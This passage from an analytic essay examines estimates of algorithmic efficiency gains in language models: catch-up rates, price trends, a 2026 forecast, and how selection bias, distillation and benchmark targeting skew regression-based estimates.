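The remaining objections concern the scores. Shah thinks Scher's rates overestimate true catch-up for three reasons: developers of later models may have tuned them more heavily to the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and later models are more likely to reason at length before answering. Shah expects leaked questions to matter least.

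The index probably also favours newer models. It included tests of agents, which use software tools over many steps, and Scher notes that almost nobody trained models for this two years earlier. A small model from 2025 may beat GPT-4 on these tests because it was trained for that kind of work, but still be worse at things the index leaves out. This is a real saving for someone who wants an agent, but it doesn't show that all of GPT-4's abilities have become as cheap to reproduce.

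If catch-up is meant to measure how much a developer has to spend to provide a certain benefit, training compute used to be a good proxy. It is a worse proxy for reasoning models, which can provide the same benefit with less training by doing more work on each question, so the user pays part of the cost. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting, so the newer models' scores include the full benefit of this extra work.

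Scher defends that choice by arguing that running costs are small in absolute terms, at least for dangerous uses. In one study of software attacks, for example, a language model produced working exploits for about $24 each, which anyone determined to do harm could afford. Shah replies that today's models matter mostly for ordinary economic tasks, where running costs affect whether people use them. Someone worried about misuse can therefore mostly ignore running costs, but a company comparing two models needs to take them into account.

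Most of the figures also exclude post-training compute. Scher believes it was under 10% of pre-training compute for the great majority of these models, which is too little to change a 16× rate. That assumption will become less safe as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, as Grok 4 already did.

By the end of the exchange, the two were close to agreement. Shah thought 16× to 26× a year was a reasonable estimate, perhaps slightly high, of how fast the compute needed to match a benchmark score falls, and agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up as a whole. They still disagreed about how much of the fall in compute reflects equally capable models.

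### Prices as a cross-check

Prices for using models offer a partial check, because they don't depend on estimates of training compute. Scher applied the same method to the price per token and found that it fell by a weighted mean of 82× a year, with a median of 37×. OpenAI has called 40× a year a reasonable estimate, and Epoch AI found declines of 9×, 40× and 900× a year for three different levels of capability.

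A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by measuring the cost of reaching a benchmark score, which fell 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× after adjusting for hardware and competition. Scher considers price trends overall to be modest evidence that catch-up is slower than 20× to 60× a year.

Training compute and inference compute can change by quite different amounts, though, because inference compute depends on how many tokens a model writes, not on how much text it learned from. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, compared with 72 billion for the older Qwen model, but it wrote seven times as many tokens on the index. Generating its answers therefore took roughly a third as much compute, while training it took an eleventh as much. At the prices Scher thought most representative,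 however, running the tests cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

Price studies therefore can't confirm or refute a figure of 16× a year for training. They do show that part of the saving in training compute is offset by a higher cost of use.

Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From the trend among OpenAI's earlier models, Epoch AI estimates how much more compute they would have needed for the same result, which implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. The estimate depends on extrapolating from one benchmark, but wasteful first models affect it less because it covers five years.

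### The forecast for September 2026

Scher turned the estimate into a testable forecast. According to the analysis, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, and gave an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah, accepting the same starting figures, predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

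The starting score appears to be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a score of 57 that November. The ten benchmark results listed in LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*, which come from Artificial Analysis, also average 57. One possible explanation is a mix-up with DeepSeek V3.2, a separate model that DeepSeek released on 1 December, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2*, before Scher last updated the data on 17 December. The error would have little effect on the main results, since scores above 45 have no weight in the mean and removing one of them barely changes the median. But it means the forecast was for a higher level of capability than its baseline model had reached.

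The index then changed so much that a score of 65 no longer meant the same thing. Version 4.0 replaced several tests in January 2026, and the best score fell from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported at the time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 32.9 in May, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, and 25.4 by July, after another revision. By the end of September, only three of the original ten benchmarks remained, some in updated form, and they made up a quarter of the total weight, according to Artificial Analysis's version history.

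Taken literally, the forecast is therefore about a score that had become almost unreachable. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the leading model, Claude Opus 5, at 63 in early August, so no model at any price had yet reached 65. Because the tests had become harder, the lack of a 65 is not evidence of how fast catch-up was.

A fairer comparison uses the least training compute that matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's capability a year later. That level was about 25 on the index used in July. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point below two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*). It was far more capable than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but may not have taken much less compute to train. If it uses all 27 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 was, it took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only a quarter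 less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

The model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with the least compute would be smaller than Qwen 3.8 27B. With 18 trillion training tokens, Scher's central forecast corresponds to about 1.8 billion parameters used for each token, Shah's to just under 3 billion, and the top of Scher's interval to nearly 18 billion. Because Qwen 3.8 27B exceeded the required level by so much, a model of 18 billion parameters or fewer could probably match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by then, which would put the result within Scher's interval. The scores and compute figures above aren't enough to determine whether a model with 2 or 3 billion parameters could do so, which is the test of a 13× to 20× rate.

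A restated forecast could use ECI, which keeps its scale when benchmarks change. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists the model's ECI as 144. The model ranked 10th of 142 at its release and now ranks 100th of 242, so many models now match or exceed it. Measuring the rate of catch-up would still require reliable compute estimates for the smallest models that reached 144 by the forecast's deadline.

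## Regression estimates of algorithmic progress

A regression uses every model in a dataset, whereas a catch-up line for one capability level uses only a few record-setting models. The regression fits one formula to the models' compute, release dates and performance, which gives separate estimates of how much performance rises with compute and with time. The researcher Anson Ho led the two best-known studies of this kind. Their main estimates are that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 3× a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and about 6× a year for finished models since 2023.

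### Separating compute from time

In a hypothetical example, a 2022 model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40, and another 2022 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50. A 2024 model trained with 10²³ FLOP also scores 50. Two years of better methods therefore added the same 10 points as a tenfold increase in compute, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.2 each year.

As a formula, with t in years, this is

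score = a + k log₁₀ C + mt

where k is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and m is 5 points a year. The yearly efficiency gain is 10^(m/k). Real models don't fall exactly on such a formula, so a regression finds the values of a, k and m that leave the smallest total squared error. The gain depends on the ratio of m to k, so a mistake in k matters even when m is right. If k were 8 instead of 10, the same 5 points a year would mean 4.2× instead of 3.2×.

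### Parameters and data that count for more each year

Ho and colleagues built time into the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. They multiply the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year Y, starting from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives

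L = E + (A/N^α) e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year = αα′ and β_year = ββ′. The exponents α and β describe how loss falls with size and data at a given date. The terms α_year and β_year describe how it falls with time at a given size. Effective data then double every (β/β_year) ln 2 years, and the same rule holds for parameters.

The team collected results for over 400 models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They measured loss on WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia articles, and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They had all the data the formula requires for 231 models, slightly more than half of which were not transformers. The main analysis uses at most three models from any paper, so that one paper with many variants cannot dominate the results.

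"Algorithmic progress in language models" tested about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The preferred version has separate values of A and B for each test set but the same exponents and time trends for all. It omits E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. The estimated compute required to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so it fell about 2.7× a year.

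In the fitted formula, effective data grew about 2.5× a year and effective parameters only 1.06×. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence that most progress comes from better data, because small changes to the fitting procedure can shift most of the gain to parameters. The combined rate is more stable, since a higher estimate for one usually comes with a lower estimate for the other.

Even a reliable estimate for data would combine gains from better text with gains from better ways of learning from the same text. In one experiment, researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data while keeping the total amount fixed. The model's perplexity (e^L) on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic progress together lowers perplexity by about 10% a year, so this change alone matched nearly four years of progress. They expect the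 effect to distort only a small number of their models.

### A wider interval after revision

In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Ho and colleagues keep the headline figure of 8 months but widen the interval to about 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to between 1.5× and 64× per year. Their preferred formula now gives 6.1 months, and pooling the different versions of the formula gives 7.5. They say they are sceptical of the fastest rates in the interval.

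Epoch AI reports that an outside researcher found a bug in the code, but that the bug had little effect on the numbers and the wider interval comes from updated data. The revision also lowers the estimated compute saving of Chinchilla scaling from 1.75–4×, depending on model size, to 1.25–1.6×.

As a check, Ho and colleagues took two fixed levels of loss and measured directly how fast the compute needed to reach them fell. It halved every 11.7 months at one level and every 16.6 months at the other, or 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Both rates are slower than the regression estimate but within its wide interval, and each is based on only a few models.

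### Capability left over after counting compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a simpler formula to benchmark results from 2023 onwards:

capability = k ln C + b

Here b is the part of a model's capability that its training compute does not explain, which Ho's team interprets as the quality of its algorithms and data. On the scale they use, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

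To estimate k, Ho's team compared models of different sizes within a family, where the developer used the same algorithms and data throughout. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 can't isolate k, because OpenAI changed both its methods and its compute between them. The within-family comparison requires compute estimates and benchmark scores for several models in a family. After the team excluded distilled models, only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each.

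These 12 models give an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. The team then calculated b for every model and found that, among the most capable models, it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. The result changes greatly with the choice of family:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
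|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

A smaller k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute contributes less to capability, more of the observed improvement must come from better methods, so b rises faster. Matching each one-point gain in b also takes more compute. Ho's team could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the older families. They trust its estimate less but saw no strong reason to leave it out.

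They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, b from the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from Llama families, b from the models with the highest b | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models with compute estimates, b from the most capable | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Least squares on compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct observation at fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

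The 2.7× estimate is probably too low. It comes from fitting a single line to models of all dates, which gives a k of 0.22. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this fit attributes some of the improvement from methods to compute.

Ordinary least squares, the standard form of regression, includes the release date alongside compute:

capability = k ln C + m(Y − Y₀)

Its estimate of m is 0.37 a year, which together with a gain of 20× implies a k of about 0.12. Including the date therefore roughly halves k and raises the estimated gain from 2.7× to 20×. Ho's team trusts the family method more, because least squares does not easily separate the effect of compute from that of time.

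To estimate progress by direct observation, the team fitted catch-up lines within ten overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 wide. The two most extreme estimates, 300× and 400×, come from bands that share two-thirds of their range, so they may be based on some of the same models. The two highest capability bands both give 2×. The team considers this method unreliable and uses it only as a check.

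### One rate for every developer and every scale

In the 2024 study's formula, algorithmic quality depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year, or xAI having better ones than a university. Ho has since called the assumption "clearly false" in an essay for Epoch AI.

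The time coefficient describes both leaders and followers only if they improve at the same rate. A constant gap between them, such as leaders always being 5× more efficient, does little harm. Suppose instead that followers become 10× more efficient each year and leaders 3×, followers make 80% of the models in every year, and k is already known. The regression averages the two rates on a logarithmic scale and gives about 8× a year, which describes neither group. A forecaster who applied that figure to the leaders for three years would expect a gain of roughly 500× instead of 27×.

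The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* show a difference of this kind, though they are highly uncertain. With k from the Llama families, the rise in b implies an efficiency gain of 6× a year among the most capable models and 9× a year among the models that make the best use of their compute. The 6× estimate is closer to a frontier rate because it tracks the most capable models, whereas the least-squares estimate of 20× pools them with all the others. MIRI's median of 16× a year comes only from catch-up gains.

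A single time coefficient also assumes that the gain is equally large at every scale. Ho and colleagues built this into their estimate for the transformer by assuming that it lowers the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, estimated at about 5%. In the revised version of their paper, they convert this into a compute saving of 8.4× at 10²² FLOP and 9.6× at 10²⁵. The small-scale experiments by Gundlach's team imply that the saving grows about fifteenfold over the same range. Ho and colleagues also tested formulas that allow such growth by letting the exponents change over time. These predicted the held-out models almost as well, so the data offer little evidence that the saving is constant rather than growing.

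Users of the estimate often drop these qualifications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists efficiency gains of 2× to 6× a year among the drivers of frontier progress, alongside growth of about 5× a year in the compute used for the largest training runs. It attributes the range to a 2024 study, and the numbers match the original interval from Ho and colleagues, not the revised one. In October 2026, Tadepalli also used the original estimate of 8.4 months and its narrower interval.

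### When compute and date rise together

Restricting the regression to leading models would seem to solve the problem of pooling. But the compute used for leading models has grown steadily with time, so their compute and release dates carry almost the same information. If compute grows at a constant rate g, then ln C = ln C₀ + gt, and the formula becomes

capability = constant + (kg + m)t

The data then reveal only the sum kg + m. Any division of it between compute and better methods fits equally well.

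The trend in leading models shows how much the value of k matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year. Assuming compute grew 4× a year, g is 1.39. If k is 0.20, compute explains 0.28 of the yearly rise and better methods explain 0.27, which means an efficiency gain of 3.9× a year. If k is 0.12, compute explains only 0.17, better methods explain 0.38, and the gain is 24×. These gains are close to the 4× and 20× that Ho's team obtained from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Choosing between the low and high estimates depends on how a few Llama models improved with size, and on the assumption that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic improve with compute at the same rate.

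In real data, compute and date don't move together perfectly, so a regression can still produce an answer, but the answer becomes less precise. Whitfill shows where this enters the mathematics, using a simplified version of the 2024 formula that keeps only the data term:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀)

The solution for both coefficients involves dividing by

Var(ln D) Var(Y) − Cov(ln D, Y)²

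which equals Var(ln D) Var(Y) (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the logarithm of data and the date. As r approaches 1, this quantity approaches zero, and small disturbances in the data cause large changes in the estimates. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors are 2.3 times as large as they would be with no correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, they are seven times as large. The same division magnifies any selection bias.

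A regression can therefore separate the effect of compute from that of time only if some models depart from the trend. A very large model trained with old methods would be ideal, but no developer has a reason to use a record amount of compute that way. Nearly all the useful departures are newer models trained with much less compute than the leading ones. They show what recent methods achieve with the amount of compute that older models used, so they strongly influence the time coefficient.

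Catch-up gains are largest in these models. The regression counts those gains as progress over time and applies the same rate to the largest training runs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* likewise finds that efficiency gains explain more of the progress in small models than in the most capable ones.

Distillation probably matters little in the 2024 study, whose data end in 2023 and measure loss on ordinary text. The main difficulty there is that most of the models are small. About 80% of those with known compute took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP to train, while Llama 2 70B took more than 80 times the top of that range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers much larger models, but from a period when learning from stronger models had become common. Its main estimate excludes models known to be distilled, but not every model trained on synthetic text.

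One alternative is to estimate the best score available at each level of compute instead of an average rate of progress. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this for six benchmarks, using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a score that only a small share of models exceed. They fitted this upper boundary to earlier models and checked whether later ones stayed within it.

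On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models within the boundary differed from the expected share by less than two percentage points. In mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept rising. This method, which needs no single time coefficient, suggests that the yearly gain differs greatly between tasks. A stable boundary is hard to reconcile with a general gain of 6× a year, unless the best earlier models were already near the top of those benchmarks.

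## How the choice of models biases the regressions

A regression needs models that depart from the trend, but these models are not a random sample. Developers run small tests to see how good their methods are, then choose how much compute to use. Whitfill argues that this can push estimates of algorithmic progress well above or below the true rate, because the datasets record a model's compute but not the quality of its developer's methods.

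Suppose two developers train models in the same year, and the first has methods that get twice as much out of each token. If the first developer uses half as much text as the second, the two models reach the same loss, and it looks as if doubling the text makes no difference. If the first developer uses twice as much text, its model has four times the effective data, but anyone who sees only the recorded figures will attribute the whole improvement to doubling the text. They would underestimate the effect of data and overestimate progress over time in the first case, and do the reverse in the second.

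### The direction of the bias

To make this precise, Whitfill adds a term ε to the data-only version of the formula. It measures how far a developer's methods are above or below the average for their date:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the formula without its last term. If ε is related to the amount of data, the estimates of β and β_year absorb part of the missing term; otherwise, leaving it out doesn't bias them.

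Let g be the yearly growth of ln D in the sample, V the variance of ln D around that trend, and c the covariance between ln D and ε. The covariance is positive if developers with better methods use more data and negative if they use less. With a large sample, the estimates (marked with a hat) approach

β̂ = β(1 + c/V)

β̂_year = β_year − βgc/V

The true rate of progress, ρ, is β_year/β. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives

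ρ̂ = (ρ + g) / (1 + c/V) − g

The estimated rate is too high when c is negative, because the denominator is then below 1, and too low when c is positive. This holds if datasets have grown over time, more data lowers loss, methods have improved, and c is greater than −V. If c were −V or less, the estimated benefit of more data would be zero or negative.

The errors in β̂ and ρ̂ offset each other along the trend. The true annual fall in log loss is β(g + ρ), and the estimated fall, β̂(g + ρ̂), is the same. A biased regression can therefore fit the historical trend perfectly while dividing it wrongly between data and methods.

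The sign of c is uncertain. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best methods, which would make c positive. But a company whose methods are good enough to win with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one, which would make c negative. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a week apart with very different compute estimates, fit this second pattern. The first pattern may be more common in samples that mix large companies with university groups, so the sign could differ between samples.

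### A simulation with a known answer

Whitfill tested the result on the dates and dataset sizes collected by Ho and colleagues, but simulated the losses so that the right answer was known. The simulation set β to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45% a year, about half the original estimate for data. Each run drew ε at random with a chosen correlation to ln D and fitted the usual regression, with 1,000 runs for each correlation.

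| Correlation between data and quality of methods | Estimated progress per year | As a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 2.5× |
| None | 45% (the true rate) | 1.6× |
| +0.5 | 16.5% | 1.2× |

The percentages are growth rates in natural logarithms, so 45% means a factor of e^0.45. The formula gives almost the same results. If g is 1 and c/V is −0.25, the estimated rate is 1.45/0.75 − 1, or 93%. If c/V is +0.25, it is 16%.

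Ho and colleagues' estimate for data was about 2.5× a year, and a true rate of 1.6× with a moderate negative correlation would be enough to produce it. The simulation doesn't show that this happened. The size of the bias depends on how much developers' methods differ within a year. Whitfill assumed that spread and warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

### The factor of nine

Experiments can be used to check the estimate of β, because experimenters hold the method fixed and vary the amount of data themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and a later reanalysis of them, give a β of around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.040 from published models. Whitfill notes that using the experimental value would make the rate of progress, β_year/β, about nine times smaller. With Ho and colleagues' β_year of 0.036, estimated progress in the use of data would fall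 from 90% a year to about 10%.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says that the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho repeats the factor of nine and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

That seems to concede too much about the factor of nine, though not about the general argument. The calculation corrects β but not β_year, and selection distorts both according to the formulas above. Suppose selection explained the whole gap, so that c/V was −0.89. If ln D grew by 1 a year, the true β_year would be −0.29, meaning methods got worse every year. Even if ln D grew by only 0.2 a year, β_year would still be negative. Within the simplified model, selection can therefore explain only part of the gap.

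Ho and colleagues had already noticed the difference and offered another explanation. Their exponents imply that loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−1/20), which is close to the older scaling law that Hoffmann's replaced. The two laws have similar slopes between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP and diverge outside that range. Many of the models in the sample fall within it, so the data can't show which exponents are right. Ho and colleagues also considered whether leaving out irreducible loss had lowered the exponents, but gave this little weight because adding it back produced very similar values.

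### Five models and one distillation

Distillation can create a negative correlation between compute and efficiency even when no developer chooses its budget strategically. For example, an invented sample might contain three frontier models and two small ones. In this sample, every tenfold increase in compute adds one level of capability, and every year of better methods adds half a level.

| Model | log₁₀ of compute | Year | Capability |
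|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Frontier 2 | 24.6 | 1 | 25.1 |
| Frontier 3 | 25.2 | 2 | 26.2 |
| Small 1 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Small 2 | 22 | 2 | 23 |

Least squares recovers both effects exactly. The slope k is 1, the yearly gain m is 0.5, and the efficiency gain is 10^(0.5/1), or 3.2× a year.

Now suppose that the developer of Small 2 distils a frontier model into it, which raises its capability from 23 to 24.5. The frontier models stay the same. The small models have now improved by 2.5 levels in two years on the same compute, an efficiency gain of 18× a year. A regression on all five models gives about 28× a year, which is above the range of 3.2× to 18× that one might expect.

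The distilled model changes both coefficients. It is small and recent but scores almost as high as much larger models, so extra compute appears to help less and k falls to 0.67, while the yearly gain m rises to 0.97. The estimated efficiency gain is 10^(0.97/0.67) per year, which is larger than the rate for either group because the slope k is lower. If the analyst had known that k was 1, the same data would have given 7.5×.

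The new line passes within 0.35 of a level of every model, so the fit would not reveal the problem. But someone who used the line to predict the frontier at fixed compute would expect a rise of 0.97 levels a year instead of 0.5.

Changing which models are in the sample, or how their compute is counted, gives very different rates:

| Sample | k | m | Estimated gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 not distilled | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.2× |
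| Small 2 distilled | 0.67 | 0.97 | 28× |
| Two more models identical to the distilled one | 0.64 | 1.02 | 41× |
| Frontier 3 missing, Small 2 distilled | 0.78 | 1.11 | 27× |
| Frontier 2's compute added to the distilled model's | 1.19 | 0.05 | 1.1× |

The leaders' methods improve by 3.2× a year in every row.

### Too many small models and too few leading ones

A regression normally gives each model equal weight, so the number of releases affects the result. Developers can distil a strong model into many small ones at little cost. If these appear mostly in the later years of a sample, they raise the estimated rate, as the two extra models do in the table. Limiting the number of models from each developer or paper reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because different developers can distil the same teacher.

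Regressions often omit leading closed models because their compute figures are unavailable. The direction of the bias depends on which models are missing. In the table, omitting Frontier 3 hardly changes the estimated gain because that model is on the same trend as the other frontier models. But it raises m, because the only model left from the final year is distilled.

If the models missing from the data are unusually efficient, the regression misses some of the leaders' progress and may underestimate the rate of efficiency gains. If they are large models that used their compute inefficiently, leaving them out can make the leaders look more efficient than they were. Analysts can add rough compute estimates for closed models, but some of these estimates are based partly on the models' performance, so they assume part of the relationship that the regression is supposed to measure.

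### Compute missing from the records

The data also count only part of the compute behind distilled models because, as Epoch AI notes, researchers usually leave out the teacher's. Adding all of the teacher's compute doesn't solve the problem. In the last row of the table, the distilled model's total includes Frontier 2's compute, so it counts as a model that used 10^24.6 FLOP to reach a level that Frontier 2 had already passed. The estimate falls to 1.1× a year, far below the leaders' 3.2×. Dividing the teacher's compute among several students would give a figure in between.

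Unrecorded post-training compute biases the estimated rate upwards if it grows faster than recorded compute. Suppose that, for every model, total compute equals the recorded amount in the first year, 1.5 times the recorded amount in the second, and 2.25 times in the third. The estimated annual gain is then 1.5 times the true one, so a true 3.2× a year looks like 4.7×. If post-training added the same percentage to recorded compute every year, it would not affect the rate.

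The growth of post-training compute therefore matters more than its size at any one date. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10× in efficiency on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. Only the part of such gains that didn't come from extra compute counts as better methods. The list's only yearly rate for post-training is an informal 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

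### Scores that rise through targeting

If developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, the time coefficient and the estimated rate rise. Epoch AI is only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates because of this, since models do generalise to some extent beyond the tests. It notes that the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson both lowered their own estimates of progress for similar reasons.

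*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for targeting. Ho's team counted a benchmark as targeted if any of eight major developers had published a score on it, and compared models' capabilities on nine such benchmarks and ten others, all created in 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 higher on the targeted set, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. The difference is not statistically significant, with an average p-value of 0.22, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

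With the paper's average k of 0.168, even a difference of 0.12 is equivalent to doubling compute. If it had built up over two years, it would raise the estimated yearly efficiency gain by a factor of about 1.4. The test also measures only the average difference between the two sets of benchmarks, but the bias in a yearly rate depends on whether targeting has increased.

Studies that measure loss avoid most of this problem but have a similar one. Later models can often use more of the preceding text to predict each token, which lowers their measured loss. Rough calculations by Ho and colleagues suggest that this could lower loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as they attribute to algorithmic progress. Some of this reduction is real progress, because models need better methods to use long passages well. Ho and colleagues also warn that researchers may have adopted more favourable test procedures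 over time, but they think the measured improvement is too large to be explained by this.

### Leaving out distilled models

The simplest remedy is to exclude distilled models. In the invented sample, this returns the estimate to 3.2× a year, because the other four models still follow the original trend. But the estimate then depends heavily on Small 1, the only remaining model whose compute departs from the frontier's steady growth.

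*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate because Ho's team wanted to know how capability depends on the compute of the final training run, especially at the frontier. Many of the distilled models in their data are probably smaller, cheaper versions of frontier models. The team acknowledges that the line between distilled and other models is unclear. Even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Many recent models have also trained on synthetic data, and the team had no good way to decide how much should disqualify a model.

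Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled for measuring catch-up, because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. They can use them to generate data, distill from them directly or have them assist with the engineering, and Scher thinks a measure of catch-up should include the benefit. Scher allows for exceptions when a developer can't get access to a stronger model. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

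The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. Leaving out distilled models would make estimates of catch-up gains too low, but including them can make estimates of frontier-advancing gains too high. One regression with a single rule for which models to include can't measure both accurately.

Including distilled models barely changed the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to the three Llama families and lowered the average k from 0.168 to 0.1625. The paper reports a gain of about 5× a year with distilled models and 6× without them, but its rounded coefficients give about 6× in both cases, so even this small difference may not be meaningful.

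This seems to conflict with the jump from 3.2× to 28× in the invented sample, but the main method differs from pooled least squares in two ways. It estimates k within families of models, so a distilled model from outside a family can't flatten the slope. It then tracks efficiency among the most capable models, and few small distilled models are among them. The paper gives no similar comparison for its pooled least-squares estimate of 20×.

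Another result suggests that known distillation had little effect. Ho's team also followed the models with the highest efficiency instead of the highest capability, an analysis in which distilled models could have mattered much more. Including them changed the estimates based on the three Llama families from 8×, 4× and 30× to 9×, 4× and 30×. Both versions may include models with undisclosed distillation or large amounts of synthetic text, so the comparison can't measure how much learning from a stronger model helps overall.

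### A separate constant for each developer

Another remedy is to give each developer its own constant in the regression, known as a developer effect. The slope then comes from comparing each developer's models with one another rather than with other developers' models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses this approach to separate developers' own advantages from improvements that all developers share.

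Developer effects, which give each company its own constant, work well if the efficiency gaps between developers stay the same. In the invented sample before distillation, one company might train the frontier models and another, always 5× more efficient, the small ones. The pooled regression then gives 6.0× a year, which is too high because the more efficient company uses less compute. If the second company is always 5× less efficient, the estimate is 2.2×, which is too low. Adding developer effects restores the estimate to 3.2× in both cases.

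The regressions fail when the gap changes, as it does when the second company distils its last model. The two small models used the same compute, so their improvement sets m at 1.25 levels a year. The frontier models improved by only 1.1 levels a year while their compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude. The only slope that fits both rates is (1.1 − 1.25)/0.6, or −0.25, which would mean more compute makes a model worse.

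Allowing each company its own rate of progress removes that contradiction, but the regression then can't estimate k. The frontier company's compute still changes in step with its release dates, and the other company's compute never changes. Estimating k with developer effects therefore requires data from companies that train models of several sizes at about the same time, and few companies publish the compute for all of those models. Even then, a company may use its best data or newest techniques only for its largest model.

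### Outside changes in compute

Economists often deal with selection by looking for an instrument, something that changes one quantity without directly affecting the others. Whitfill suggests finding one that changes how much compute developers use without changing the quality of their methods, but does not name a candidate.

Suppose a storm delays half of the new data centres in a country. If the affected developers then train with half as much compute as the others (0.3 orders of magnitude less) and their models score 0.3 levels lower on average, k is 1. The comparison is fair because the delays were unrelated to the developers' skill. It would still need many developers, because with only four or five, ordinary differences between them could hide the effect.

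Chip export controls limit some developers' compute from outside, but they can't serve as an instrument for compute because they may also change efficiency. A developer short of chips has a strong reason to find more efficient methods or to learn from a stronger model.

### Experiments with assigned methods and compute

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by training an old and a new design at each of several compute levels, or by assigning designs to compute levels at random. Better designs then don't tend to receive more or less compute than worse ones.

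Gundlach's team found less progress between 2012 and 2023 in its experiments than Ho and colleagues estimated by regression. The gap is a factor of 3 to 6.5, depending on the estimate used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists possible reasons for the 6.5× gap, including better data selection, better tokenization, many small innovations the team didn't test, and errors in the fitted exponents. A regression that overstated progress would also produce a gap in this direction, so the comparison can't show whether the experiments or the regression is wrong.

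In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development rests on shaky data and assumptions, and that better experiments are needed to make progress.

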